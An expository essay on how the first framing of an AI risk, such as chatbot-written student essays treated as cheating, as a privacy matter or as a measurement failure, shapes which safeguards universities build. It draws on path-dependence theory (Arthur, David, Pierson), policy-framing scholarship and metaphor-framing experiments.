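# How the First Framing of an AI Risk Shapes Which Safeguards Get Built

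## Framing, safeguards and lock-in: the basic ideas

Framing a risk means settling what kind of problem it is, who causes it and who should deal with it. People seldom agree on these points when a new risk from artificial intelligence (AI) appears. When chatbots began to write passable student essays, some university staff saw cheating, others saw a leak of personal data, and others saw coursework that no longer measured what students knew. Each group was partly right. People have faced similar choices over faked images, advanced computer chips and the most capable AI models. The first framing may matter a great deal, because people write rules, buy tools and hire staff to fit it, and those are harder to change than the framing itself. Researchers can test whether it matters and how much.

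### Framing and safeguard

The communication scholar Robert Entman wrote a widely used definition of framing. In the passage given in Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)*, framing means selecting parts of a situation and making them stand out to promote a particular definition of the problem, account of its cause, moral judgement or remedy. This can be done without saying anything false. A tutor who calls a chatbot essay cheating may be right and still draw attention to the student and away from the kind of essay the course sets.

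A safeguard is any rule, tool, test or institution that people use to reduce a risk. Safeguards rarely stand alone. A plagiarism checker comes with a licence fee, a setting in the software students use to submit work, a member of staff who reads the reports, a disciplinary code and a panel that hears the cases. A control architecture is the whole set of safeguards around one risk, together with the offices, contracts and laws that run them. A university can switch off a tool in an afternoon, but the rest of the architecture takes longer to undo because it includes people's jobs and signed contracts.

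### One essay under three framings

Suppose a history student hands in an essay that a chatbot wrote.

If the university treats this as misconduct, the problem is the student's dishonesty, and staff need a way to catch it and a procedure to punish it. The tutor runs the essay through a detector, which is software that estimates how much of a text a machine wrote, and sends a high score to the office that handles academic discipline. That office calls the student to a hearing. The money goes to software companies and disciplinary staff. *California colleges spend millions to catch plagiarism and AI* (2025), an investigation by the US newsroom The Markup, uses purchase records to show that the California State University system paid over $1.1 million in 2025 for Turnitin, a long-established plagiarism checker, including $163,000 for its newer AI detector. *Validity matters more than cheating*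 (Dawson, Bearman and colleagues, 2024) notes that some universities employ whole teams who deal only with cheating. A conduct officer or a panel makes the final decision, and an international student who is repeatedly found guilty can lose their visa.

The hearing depends on evidence, and procedures built for plagiarism work badly for AI-written text. Goldbach (2026), who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, describes the problem in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*. A copied paragraph had a source and a publication date that nobody at a hearing could dispute, whereas an AI detector gives a number and no source.

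A privacy officer who hears of the same essay will want to know what the student typed into the chatbot. Perhaps the course included interviews with named people, and the student pasted in the transcripts. To the privacy officer, the harm is that an outside company now holds them, whoever wrote the essay. The remedies are limits on what people may enter and a list of vetted suppliers. Harvard University's *Generative AI Guidelines* follow this pattern. Staff and students may not put confidential material, such as student records or unpublished research data, into publicly available tools. Harvard buys other tools under contracts in which suppliers promise not to train their models on the data, and its Information Security and Data Privacy office must assess every supplier's tool before anyone uses it for university work. Individual schools decide how students may use AI in coursework. A student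 who entered nothing confidential would not break the privacy rules, even if the chatbot wrote the whole essay.

Under this framing, the budget goes to licences, and authority goes to the people who run computing and purchasing. Harvard's first university-wide message on AI, in July 2023, stressed confidential data, and The Harvard Crimson listed the chief information officer among the message's three senders. Cal State's chief procurement officer signed a $17 million contract with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in January 2025. In *A dirty secret in disguise*, an opinion piece in a student newspaper, DeHoyos objects that the faculty never consented. Cal State wanted privacy from the deal, but its main aim was to give everyone on its campuses access to ChatGPT. Still, the deal shows that purchasing officials act for a university once it treats AI as a matter of choosing a supplier.

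The third possibility is that the essay is a failed measurement. Dawson and colleagues argue for this view. A piece of work is valid, in their sense, if it represents what the student can actually do, and an essay task that relies on students not using AI, without any means of stopping them, cannot support that inference. The fault then lies in the task. The student gets no credit, because the essay is no evidence of ability, but Dawson and colleagues call this "simply assessment, not punishment", and the student may try again under conditions that staff can check. (Dawson has taken funding both from Turnitin and from Australia's higher education regulator, though not for this article.)

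The remedy here is supervised or otherwise secure assessment. The University of Melbourne's *Secure assessment* defines this as work where staff can have high confidence that the student did the task and kept to the rules. The principles in *Assuring learning at Melbourne* require at least half the marks in a subject to come from such work, unless the degree as a whole has its own secure scheme. *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026) describes a two-lane model at the University of Bath, where an assessment either takes place in a closed, AI-free setting or assumes that students will use AI. Spending shifts to exam rooms, invigilators and lecturers' time for rewriting courses. Authority shifts to the people in charge of teaching. Melbourne's AI task force meets under the deputy vice-chancellor for academic affairs (Universitas 21, 2025), and the Teaching and Learning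 Committee endorsed the assessment framework at the University of Newcastle in Australia (2025).

Whether a tool counts as a safeguard or a risk can depend on the framing. The Markup found that Turnitin requires "perpetual, irrevocable" rights over the student writing it receives, and Turnitin built its AI detector with that writing. For a conduct officer the detector is a safeguard, but a privacy officer has good reason to list it as a risk.

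There are other framings besides these three. Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, objects to sorting AI use into permitted use and cheating at all, because for people who write in a second language it is a question of learning. A university can also adopt more than one framing. Cal State has paid for the detector and the chatbot in the same year, and its OpenAI contract is now worth $39 million over three years, according to Hyson (2026), in *SDSU students call on university system to cancel contract with OpenAI*. Anyone describing how such an institution framed AI therefore has to specify whose framing they mean, and when.

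### Path dependence and lock-in

A process is path dependent if its outcome depends on its early steps and not only on the merits of the options. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, traces this to increasing returns, where each adoption of an option makes it more attractive to the next adopter. Small early events can then have large consequences. Turnitin's store of student papers, which The Markup put at 1.9 billion in June 2025, shows how that might work. Each university that joins adds its students' essays, the larger store catches more reused essays, and the next university has a better reason to join.

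Path dependence can lead to a good outcome. Lock-in is the bad case, in which people keep using a safeguard although they know of a better one and could have it, because the switching costs (what they would have to spend, relearn or give up) have become too high. The University of California, Berkeley, has a ten-year contract with Turnitin worth nearly $1.2 million, and many colleges have built the software into the system through which students submit all their work, where it scans every assignment by default.

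Writers on AI distinguish the two terms slightly differently. *Expert Assessment* (2025), a study of AI's environmental risks, reserves lock-in for cases where a past choice puts the alternatives effectively out of reach. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) requires only that a choice become difficult to reverse. The looser definition suits safeguards better, since a determined institution can get rid of almost any of them. But the term can also be used too loosely. *Expert Assessment* applies "governance lock-in" to regulators' present focus on AI's direct environmental effects, though a narrow focus alone is not lock-in. One would have to show that the regulators knew of a better approach, could have taken it, and found the change too expensive.

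*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings, takes its argument for focusing on the first framing from the political theorist Langdon Winner. He wrote in 1980 that "by far the greatest latitude of choice exists the very first time" people introduce a technique. After that, money and habit narrow the options.

Institutions keep changing their safeguards, either by adjustment or by reframing. An adjustment keeps the framing. For example, Turnitin now flags less text to reduce false positives, which are innocent cases marked as violations. Wonkhe's *AI policies (and related misconduct policies) across the UK* (2026), a review of procedures at all 140 UK universities, found growing reliance on students' declarations and admissions and on vivas (oral examinations). These replace one kind of evidence with another, but the procedure is still a case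 against a student. A reframing replaces the description of the problem. Australia's regulator, TEQSA, urged one when it told institutions in *Enacting assessment reform in a time of artificial intelligence* (2025) to put redesigned assessment ahead of spending on detection.

### Three claims and what else could explain them

The weakest claim about framing is that certain framings and safeguards tend to occur together. For example, institutions that describe the problem as cheating would tend to own detectors, while those that describe it as one of measurement would tend to hold supervised exams. To test this, a researcher collects many policies, codes how each describes the problem, records which safeguards each institution has, and checks whether the two match more often than expected by chance. Entman's definition allows a recommended remedy to be part of the frame, so a researcher who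 infers the framing from the remedies will always find a match and learn nothing from it. The researcher therefore has to identify the framing from what people wrote about the problem and its cause, and the safeguards from budgets, contracts and procedures.

A stronger claim is that the framing causes the choice of safeguard, so the same people would have built something else if they had described the essay differently. Finding many policies that match their framings cannot establish this, because several other explanations fit the same pattern. Establishing it requires either an experiment in which randomly assigned groups read different descriptions of the same facts and then choose remedies, or a comparison of institutions that had similar money, suppliers and laws but started from different framings.

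Cost is the plainest influence on safeguards other than framing. San Francisco State University lost its AI detector in June 2024 because Turnitin had begun to charge extra for it, according to the notice to staff, *Discontinuation of TurnItIn AI detection tool availability* (Alvarado, 2024). The notice contains no sign that anyone there had changed their mind about cheating. Cost and framing can also influence the same decision. California's community colleges and the University of California are discussing their own AI systems, both to save money and to avoid data-security risks, according to LAist's *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026). An observer of the purchase could not tell which motive decided it.

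Vendors may also influence how universities frame AI. According to Alvarado, Turnitin turned on its AI detector for all customers in February 2023, free of charge. Most Cal State campuses had licensed the company's plagiarism checker since 2014. A university could therefore have an AI detector before any committee had met to decide what sort of problem AI was, and having the tool may have encouraged talk of cheating. Dawson and colleagues worry that universities are letting companies that benefit from high rates of cheating help define it.

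Existing safeguards could also shape how a university frames a new risk. Harvard University's *Initial guidelines for use of generative AI tools* (2023) relied on existing university policies and created no new ones. An institution with working data rules may describe a new technology as a data problem because it already has a way to handle one.

The role of law is harder to determine. Australian universities may graduate only students who have met the stated learning outcomes, and the University of New England changed its assessment to meet its regulatory obligations, according to UNE Life's *Assessment Structure Fact Sheet* (2026). UNSW also calls compliance with the regulator an urgent priority. The law could explain supervised assessment in Australia without any framing, but the legal standards, which date from 2015, already describe the task as assuring learning, so a framing may have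 been at work inside the law years before chatbots appeared. Independent cases are also hard to count. Every Australian higher education provider submitted an action plan on AI in July 2024 at the regulator's request, so dozens of universities' responses are closer to one observation than to dozens. England may go the same way. Times Higher Education's *OfS pushes in-person exams ‘to protect sector’s reputation’* (2026) reports that the English regulator, the Office for Students, expects secure assessment to mean AI-free testing in many cases.

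Finally, people may choose the safeguards they think will work. Curtin University, also in Australia, disabled Turnitin's AI detector from January 2026 and advises its lecturers against banning AI in unsupervised work, because nobody can reliably detect it. On this account, universities adopt detectors while they seem accurate and drop them when they do not, and framing AI use as "cheating" has little influence on either decision.

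The strongest claim is that a safeguard stays in place even after its framing is found to be wrong. A fair test of a framing is whether its account of the problem and its cause holds up. The misconduct framing treats AI use as a sign of dishonesty. Fleming and Harrison-Graves cite a survey in which 94 per cent of students used generative AI in completing assessed work. Much of that use may have been within the rules, so the figure is not evidence that nearly everyone cheats, but use this common cannot by itself identify the students who do.

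Evidence for this claim has to show by what date the people in charge knew of the error, that a better safeguard was available to them, and that they kept the old one. It also has to include some sign that switching costs were the reason, which is the hardest part to get. An English teacher at College of the Canyons, a community college near Los Angeles, told The Markup that Turnitin's text matching almost never finds traditional plagiarism any more, but that he would keep using the software. That could be lock-in, habit, or a reasonable belief that the checker still deters copying. The record is also skewed, because safeguards that stay in place attract investigations, while a detector that lapses over a fee gets a short notice on a university website.

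Several kinds of evidence bear on these claims. Economists and political scientists have modelled how early choices persist, psychologists have run experiments on framing, and other researchers have coded policy texts. There are also case histories of universities, content moderation, export controls and AI laboratories, comparisons between regulators who described the same risk differently, and examples of framings that people later corrected.

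## Theories of why an early choice persists

A safeguard can outlast the reasons for it even if nobody is being stubborn. In the 1980s, economists showed that a series of people can each choose sensibly among the options available at the time and still leave everyone with the worse one. Political scientists later applied the idea to laws and public bodies. These theories start from a given set of options. Separate work on policy language deals with an earlier step, how describing a problem makes some remedies seem obvious while others never come up.

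### Arthur's adoption model

The economist Brian Arthur set out the standard model in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). His reasoning about technologies also applies to safeguards. Suppose that universities choose in random order between safeguard A (detection software) and safeguard B (supervised exams). At half of them, staff regard AI-written essays as cheating and value A at 10 points and B at 8. At the other half, staff regard the essays as a failed measurement and value B at 10 and A at 8. Each university that adopts an option raises that option's value by 1 point for all later choosers, whatever their framing. Each university takes the option with the higher value and keeps it. In a tie, staff follow their own preference.

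Everything then depends on A's lead, which is the number of universities that have chosen A minus the number that have chosen B.

| A's lead | Advantage of A to those who prefer A | Advantage of A to those who prefer B | Who picks A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | −2 | Only those who prefer it |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | Only those who prefer it |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | Everyone |
| 20 | 22 | 18 | Everyone |

Once A leads by more than 2, everyone picks A, and each new choice adds to the lead. The same happens with B if it gets that far ahead.

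The order in which universities choose decides the result, even when the mix of framings is the same. Suppose three universities prefer detectors and three prefer supervised exams. If the three that prefer detectors choose first, detectors lead by three, the others follow, and all six end up with detectors. If the three that prefer supervised exams choose first, all six end up with supervised exams. If the two groups alternate, each safeguard gets three universities and neither is locked in.

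*Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix that works through the mathematics, treats the lead as a random walk between two points of no return. In the example, the lead goes up or down by 1 with equal chance until it reaches 3 in either direction. When A's lead is *x*, its chance of winning is (*x* + 3)/6. That chance is one half at the start, two thirds after one university chooses A, and five sixths after two. On average, nine universities choose before the outcome is settled, but the first three settle it one time in four.

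Now suppose that A has a lead of 20 when everyone comes to agree that the cheating framing was wrong. Every university that has yet to choose now prefers B but still takes A, because the lead is worth 20 points and the preference only 2. B would have to improve by 18 points before any of them chose it. That gap is nine times the size of the original disagreement, and it grows by a point with each new adopter.

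Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an early version of the paper, thought the most common case in practice was roughly that people adopt a technology that suits the conditions of the time, and by the time those conditions change, users and other equipment have adapted to it. He gave the programming language FORTRAN and the narrow gauge of British railways as examples. He concluded that a small government subsidy can tip the process near the start, but only a large one will move anybody after lock-in.

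How quickly an early choice locks in depends on how much each adopter adds to its value. In the version of Arthur's numbers that the economic historian Douglas Puffert reproduces in *Path Dependence*, it takes ten adopters to add 1 point. One option must then lead by more than 20 adopters before everyone picks it, which takes 441 choices on average. If returns were this weak for a safeguard, most such contests would still be open after all of the UK's roughly 140 universities had chosen. Showing that a safeguard gains something from being popular is therefore not enough to explain why an early choice persists.

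Some safeguards may lose value as they spread. Arthur's example is hydroelectric power, which gets more expensive as the good dam sites run out. Supervised exams could also get more expensive if the universities in one city compete for halls and invigilators. Adopters then turn to whichever option is behind, and in Arthur's model each of the two options ends up with about half the adopters, regardless of who chose first.

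The adopters in Arthur's model also choose only once, cannot wait, and ignore what others will do later. A university that renews its detector every year has more freedom. But Arthur's 1989 paper shows that lock-in can get worse when adopters form rational expectations about later choices, since they may pick an option because they expect it to win.

### The keyboard and its critics

*Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, by the economic historian Paul David (1985), traces the most famous example of lock-in, the layout of the typewriter keyboard. By 1873 Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, had rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop the metal arms from jamming. The gun maker Remington took over the machine and finished the layout, and by the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 of these typewriters. Other makers had designs that did not jam. The home row of one rival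 layout, the "Ideal", had ten letters that can spell over 70 per cent of English words. Yet by the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY, just as the mechanical reason for it was disappearing.

David attributes QWERTY's persistence to touch typing, which came in during the late 1880s and which people first learned on Remington's machines. Typists' skills had to match the machines, so each office that bought a QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, which gave other offices more reason to buy one. Makers could change the keys on their machines cheaply, but typists could not easily change their habits, so the makers adopted QWERTY.

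University conduct officers who have learned to read similarity reports, and panels that have learned to weigh them, are somewhat like the typists in David's account, because their skills took years to build. A software company can change its product to suit them in one update. On David's reasoning, the tools around a procedure should therefore change more readily than the procedure itself, and adjustments should be much more common than reframings.

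David also believed that the world had ended up with the wrong keyboard. August Dvorak had patented a supposedly better layout in the 1930s, and David cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the gain in speed repaid the cost of retraining within ten days. In *The Fable of the Keys* (1990), Liebowitz and Margolis found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior. Their article *Typing Errors* (Reason, 1996) describes how they eventually found a copy of the Navy study with an organisation of Dvorak enthusiasts in Vermont.

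The study was poor. Fourteen typists retrained on Dvorak machines went from 32 to 56 words a minute, a gain of 75 per cent, while 18 typists given more training on QWERTY gained 28 per cent. But the investigators calculated the Dvorak gain from the first and last test scores, and the QWERTY gain from the averages of the first four and last four. Averaging the starting scores alone cut the measured QWERTY gain by almost half. Dvorak held the patent on his keyboard and, according to Earle Strong, a professor who later studied the question for the US government, had run the experiment himself.

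Strong's test in the 1950s found the opposite. Ten government typists needed well over 25 days of training, four hours a day, to get back to their old speed on the new keyboard. Strong then gave them further training alongside ten matched QWERTY typists, and the QWERTY typists improved faster.

The critics won the argument about retraining, but they did not refute all of David's account. Puffert points out that they never addressed David's explanation for QWERTY's early success, which was that independent typing schools taught touch typing on it first. Puffert also cites an estimate by the ergonomics expert Donald Norman that QWERTY is about 10 per cent less efficient than the alternatives. So early events may well have decided which keyboard people use, though people may still be right to keep it.

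In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three situations that writers on path dependence tend to treat as one. An early choice may persist and do no harm. It may persist and turn out worse than an alternative whose merits nobody could have known at the time, which is regrettable but not an error. Or it may persist even though people knew, or could have known, of a better, feasible option that was worth the cost of switching. They considered only the third a failure, and thought it rare.

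Liebowitz and Margolis set a stricter test than lock-in. A university may know that supervised exams would measure its students better, but also that the halls and invigilators would cost more than the improvement is worth. If it keeps its detector for that reason, it is locked in, but by their standard it has decided correctly.

Liebowitz and Margolis also doubted that a bad lock-in could last, because somebody stands to gain by breaking it. In Arthur's second numerical example, all adopters have the same tastes. Option A starts at 10 points and gains 1 for every ten adopters, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. B is better once each has more than about thirty adopters, but everyone takes A because it is worth more when they choose. Liebowitz and Margolis replied that an owner of B could pay people to go first. If the points rise evenly with each adopter, paying the first twenty enough to make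 B as attractive as A would cost about 63 points. By the hundredth adopter, the group would be about 390 points better off than if all had taken A, and the owner could recover the payments from later customers.

The reply works when someone owns the better option and can subsidise early adopters, then charge later ones. Turnitin owns its AI detector and did much the same, supplying it free in 2023 and charging for it later. Nobody owns the oral exam, so no company can subsidise the first twenty universities to adopt it and recover the money from the next hundred, though a government or a regulator could pay. The market force that might replace a poor safeguard with a better one therefore favours safeguards that a company can sell.

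There is some evidence of harmful lock-in, but not much. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for markets that stayed with an inferior product and found none. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021) quotes their conclusion that the danger lies "more in the minds of theorists" than in actual markets.

The best case on the other side is probably Britain's coal wagons. British railways used very small ones until the middle of the twentieth century. Puffert reports Scott's estimate that replacing them and related equipment would have cut railway operating costs by about 56 per cent and earned society a return of about 24 per cent a year. Van Vleck defended the small wagons as convenient for small deliveries, but Scott found few customers who benefited. The railways could not profit from the change, because the collieries owned many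 of the wagons and regulations obliged the railways to carry them or pay compensation. The small wagons disappeared only after the state had nationalised the railways and the coal industry.

Whether a switch is "worth the cost" therefore depends on who pays for it and who benefits. The rules that made the change unprofitable for the railways were reasonable when the government wrote them, to protect wagon owners from the railway companies. Protective rules in a control architecture can create the same problem when the people who would have to replace a safeguard are not the ones harmed by keeping it.

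### Why institutions are harder to change than products

The political scientist Pierson traced path dependence to increasing returns and argued that it should be at least as common in politics as in markets. He adopted Arthur's account of the four sources of increasing returns, all of which apply to safeguards.

An early choice can persist because of set-up costs. Writing a misconduct code and training a panel is expensive, while hearing one more case under the code is cheap. Learning also matters, because the officers who run a procedure get better at running it. Coordination matters when a safeguard is more useful because others have it too. If every university in a country uses the same definition of misconduct, a student's record makes sense when the student moves, and a university that drops the definition has to justify the change. Finally, staff who expect a system to last will build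 their own work around it, which makes it more likely to last.

Institutions also shape which skills people develop. Sunlight Foundation's *Positive Feedback in the Political (Pierson's Path Dependence)* (2008) quotes a remark Pierson took from the economist Douglass North, that people "will invest in becoming good pirates" where the rules reward piracy. Someone who has spent ten years investigating plagiarism has built a career on the misconduct framing and may sincerely defend it.

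Pierson argues that early choices are especially likely to persist in politics because most political goods need many people to act together, formal institutions are numerous and hard to change, those in power can use their power to strengthen their position, and results are hard to judge. These reasons bear on the dispute over keyboards, where Liebowitz and Margolis relied on buyers who can compare products and sellers who profit from a better one. A university panel has no competitor, and its errors are hard to see because nobody learns when a detector misses an AI-written essay.

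David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, compared an organisation's information channels and codes to durable equipment, because the organisation cannot work without them and they are expensive to replace. A framing can persist by being built into them. Suppose a university's case system has a box for "plagiarism" and a box for "collusion" but none for "the task did not measure anything". A tutor who has to report a chatbot essay will tick one of the boxes, whatever they believe about it, and next year's statistics will show a rise in misconduct.

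Stix (2021) applied the same reasoning to AI policy in *Foundations for the Future*, a paper on how to build public bodies for AI. Stix warned that different designs would set governments on different paths, as would decisions not to create a body. Governments facing a surprise tend to use the institutions and legal texts they already have, because that is quicker than making new ones. Because adding an institution can be easier than changing or closing one, reform often happens through layering, in which new rules are added while the old ones stay in force. Stix relied on earlier research on institutions and did not measure these effects for AI, which had few dedicated public bodies in 2021.

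An early choice can provoke a reaction against it instead of reinforcing itself. A heavy-handed detector, for instance, may turn students and staff against detection altogether. Pierson notes that some scholars use "path dependence" for any case in which earlier events affect later ones, but reserves the term for self-reinforcing processes.

### How descriptions limit the remedies

In Arthur's model the adopters know both options and disagree only about which is better. The Australian political theorist Carol Bacchi looked at an earlier stage. In *Analysing Policy* (2009) she argued that every policy contains an account of the problem it is supposed to solve, which she calls the problem representation, and that one can infer this account from the remedy. If a government responds to the small number of women in senior posts by offering women training, the policy implies that the women lack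 skills, rather than that employers discriminate or that the jobs are impossible to combine with raising children.

Bacchi asks six questions about a policy. What does the policy represent the problem to be? What assumptions lie behind this account of the problem? How did the account come about? What does it leave unexamined, and could one think about the problem differently? What effects does the account have? How have people spread and defended it, and how might others replace it? Bacchi asks analysts to put the same questions to their own proposals.

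A rule that tutors must run every essay through an AI detector, for example, represents the problem as undeclared machine writing by individual students. It relies on the assumption that such writing can be told apart from a student's own, and it leaves the essay task itself unexamined. One effect is that a file is opened on the student but not on the course. Bacchi's questions are useful for noticing such things, and researchers have applied them to real university rules on AI.

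Bacchi infers a policy's framing from its remedy, as Entman's definition also allows, so her method cannot show that a framing causes a safeguard. She was not trying to test cause and effect, but researchers who want to can use her question about silences to list remedies that a policy could have included, then check whether its makers ever discussed them.

In *Frame Reflection* (1994), the planning scholar Donald Schön and the sociologist Martin Rein distinguished ordinary policy disagreements, which people can settle by looking at the facts, from controversies in which the parties' frames determine which facts they treat as relevant. One of their illustrations is a run-down city neighbourhood. Planners who call it "blighted" think of it as diseased, so clearing it and rebuilding seems the natural cure. Planners who see the same neighbourhood as a low-income community with strong ties will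 want to repair the houses and let the residents stay.

Evidence alone does not end a dispute of this kind. If a study finds many false positives, a conduct officer will ask for a better detector, while a colleague who thinks the assessment is at fault will conclude that detection was the wrong goal. Schön and Rein hoped that people could learn to examine their own frames, particularly when they have to design something together.

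They also distinguished the frames people use to persuade from the frames that guide what institutions do. A university may declare that AI is a learning issue and still send students to the misconduct office. Researchers who read only the declaration would wrongly conclude that the university's framing had changed.

Competing descriptions can also gain organised supporters. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that interpretations of AI can, under some conditions, lead to coalitions, policy demands and collective action. A framing is harder to withdraw once a coalition has campaigned on it.

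David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a dilemma of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a technology early on, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is a British royal commission that, early in the twentieth century, thought the most serious problem with the motor car was the dust it threw up from untarred roads.

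Tar was a good safeguard against the dust that cars raised, but a commission that framed the car as a dust problem had no reason to think about how cars would reshape cities.

In Arthur's terms, adopting a technology teaches people about it and also makes it harder to act on what they learn. The economist Robin Cowan made this explicit in a 1991 model that Liebowitz and Margolis discuss. Each time people try a technology, they learn more about how good it is and also improve it relative to its untried rivals. They can then settle on one option before they have learned enough about the others. Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are cheap to correct and counting the cost of being wrong as part of an option's price. A university that followed this advice would take a one-year licence over a ten-year one, even at a higher annual fee, while it was unsure what kind of problem it had.

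### Three routes from framing to safeguard

Together these theories give three ways in which a first framing can affect the safeguards that follow.

One theory is that the first framing limits which options people think of, before anyone spends money. A committee asked how to catch cheats will list detectors, declarations and oral exams, and may never mention redesigning the course. Bacchi writes about this effect, as do Schön and Rein. It should be easy to reverse, since people who hear a better description can think of other remedies the same day.

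Another theory is that an early choice persists through the office that receives the problem, because its staff bring the tools they already use. The engineer George Stephenson built one of the first modern railways, the Liverpool and Manchester, to the gauge he knew from a coal tramway near Newcastle, and about half the world's railways still use it. Puffert notes that a rival team bidding for the contract had proposed a gauge over nine inches wider. Nuclear power may have followed a similar course. According to Cowan, governments hurried a reactor design adapted from submarines into civilian use during the Cold War, and later engineering experience with the design kept it the sensible choice.

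With this route, it is easy to confuse cause and effect, because an office with existing rules may itself have produced the framing. If the framing appears in writing before any office is responsible for the risk, it is more likely to be the cause.

Finally, an early framing can have lasting effects through the investments that follow it. Once the conduct office is responsible for the problem, it buys software, trains investigators and writes procedures, and other institutions adapt to them. From then on, the process is the one Arthur, David and Pierson described, and the original framing may no longer matter much, because people can abandon it and keep everything built on it.

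The routes usually operate in sequence, and each step is harder to undo than the one before, so a framing that is easy to correct in a speech may be hard to correct once it is part of a budget.

### Predictions that could fail

If investment keeps a safeguard in place, then once people accept that the framing was wrong, safeguards that are harder to replace should change later than those that are easier to replace. A high annual fee gives a university a reason to cancel, as San Francisco State's loss of its detector showed, whereas having to retrain a panel or rewrite every course gives it a reason to keep what it has. A researcher could test this by ranking safeguards by the money, contracts and training needed to replace them, then measuring how long each one lasted after the institution acknowledged the error. If an easily withdrawn page of guidance lasts as long as a system with forty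 trained staff, habit or real belief in the safeguard would be a better explanation than investment.

Contract renewals provide another test. Puffert calls the persistence of equipment that people have already paid for the most trivial kind of path dependence, since it ends when the equipment wears out. If contracts alone explain why a safeguard lasts, changes should cluster at renewal dates. When Berkeley's ten-year contract with Turnitin expires, the money already spent on it will be no reason to renew. If universities keep renewing after they have acknowledged that the framing was wrong, something else is keeping the safeguard in place, such as staff skills or the habits of neighbouring institutions.

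New institutions can help distinguish lock-in caused by switching costs from lock-in caused by the number of users, as in Arthur's model. A university founded after the correction has no trained panel or old contract. If it chooses the newer safeguard while older universities keep theirs, the obstacle is each older university's own switching costs. If it also buys the old safeguard, the advantage must come from the number of others who use it. If old and new institutions change at the same time, both kinds of lock-in had little effect.

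If an early framing persists because it determines which office handles the problem, then moving the problem to another office should change the safeguards even when nobody rewrites the description. For example, if a university transfers AI cases from the conduct office to the teaching committee but leaves its policy text alone, supervised or redesigned assessment should become more common within a year or two. If the teaching committee keeps buying detectors, the description matters more than the office, or both matter less than price.

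Liebowitz and Margolis's scepticism also implies that an old safeguard should give way fairly quickly when a company owns a better one, because the company can subsidise early adopters. The old safeguard should last only where nobody owns the alternative or where, as with the coal wagons, the rules stop the people who would pay for the change from sharing in the gain. If a worse safeguard survived for years against a well-funded commercial rival without such a rule to protect it, that would be strong evidence against their view.

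## Experiments on how a framing changes the remedy people choose

One of the three ways a framing can shape which safeguards get built is by limiting the remedies people think of. Psychologists can test this effect directly with randomised experiments, in which differences between the groups cannot be due to cost, law or a vendor's offer.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in Addison, an invented city. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half that it was a virus infecting it. Both versions gave the same crime figures. An earlier survey had asked 28 people how to deal with a real beast or virus. They wanted to hunt and cage the beast, and to trace the source of the virus and stop its spread. The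 students' remedies for crime followed the same pattern. Among those who read about a beast, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or longer sentences, compared with 56 per cent of those who read about a virus. The rest proposed social reform, such as better schools.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky then ran four more experiments online to find out how this worked. Changing a single word, so that crime was either "a beast" or "a virus" ravaging the city, still produced a gap of 17 points. Many people had answered "more police", which could mean arrests or a reassuring presence on the street. When the researchers sorted those answers by what each person thought police officers were for, the gap grew to 22 points. The word had no effect when people supplied a synonym for it before reading a report that didn't use it to describe crime.

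Although the metaphor influenced the students, only 3 per cent picked it out when Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked which part of the report had swayed them. Most pointed to the crime statistics. Interviewing a committee about its reasons is therefore a poor way to find out whether a framing affected its decision.

The other two experiments are more relevant to first framings. People chose one of four topics to investigate before making a recommendation: schools and youth programmes, the economy, the police, or prisons. Those who had read "beast" were more likely to choose police or prisons, so the word affected the evidence they wanted as well as the remedy. A university that first treats AI as a cheating problem may similarly collect figures on cheating and find its framing confirmed. The list of topics seems to have mattered more than the word, though. Only 30 per cent of people chose police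 or prisons, whereas 62 per cent had proposed enforcement when they had to think of a remedy themselves. The comparison is rough, because choosing what to investigate is a different task from recommending a remedy.

When Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved the metaphor from the first sentence of the report to the last, it had no effect, even though people read it just before choosing a remedy. They concluded that an early metaphor shapes how readers interpret what follows, including ambiguous phrases such as "defense systems". This is direct evidence that coming first matters, at least within a paragraph.

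### The replication dispute

Thibodeau and Boroditsky later reported, in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), that the metaphor still influenced people who chose from a list of remedies. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning* (2014), Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers tried to repeat that result with a stricter design. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and removed the supporting metaphors from half the texts. In two of their four experiments, they asked people for their preferences both before and after reading the text.

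Steen and colleagues tested 253 people in the Netherlands and then 259, 252 and 1,026 in the United States, and the frame made no difference in any of the four experiments. The first three were small, and each had about a 70 per cent chance of missing a small effect. The fourth was large enough to have a good chance of detecting one. Enforcement was the first choice of 53 per cent of people who read "beast", 55 per cent who read "virus" and 56 per cent who read "problem".

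Reading the report seemed to change people's minds, whichever version they read. Steen and colleagues counted how many of each person's top two remedies were enforcement measures. The average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in the Netherlands and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the first American experiment. Part of the rise may come from a difference between the questions, since the first was about the country's ten largest cities and the second was about one city where crime was climbing fast. Even so, a vivid incident report may push a committee towards enforcement, whatever term it uses for the problem.

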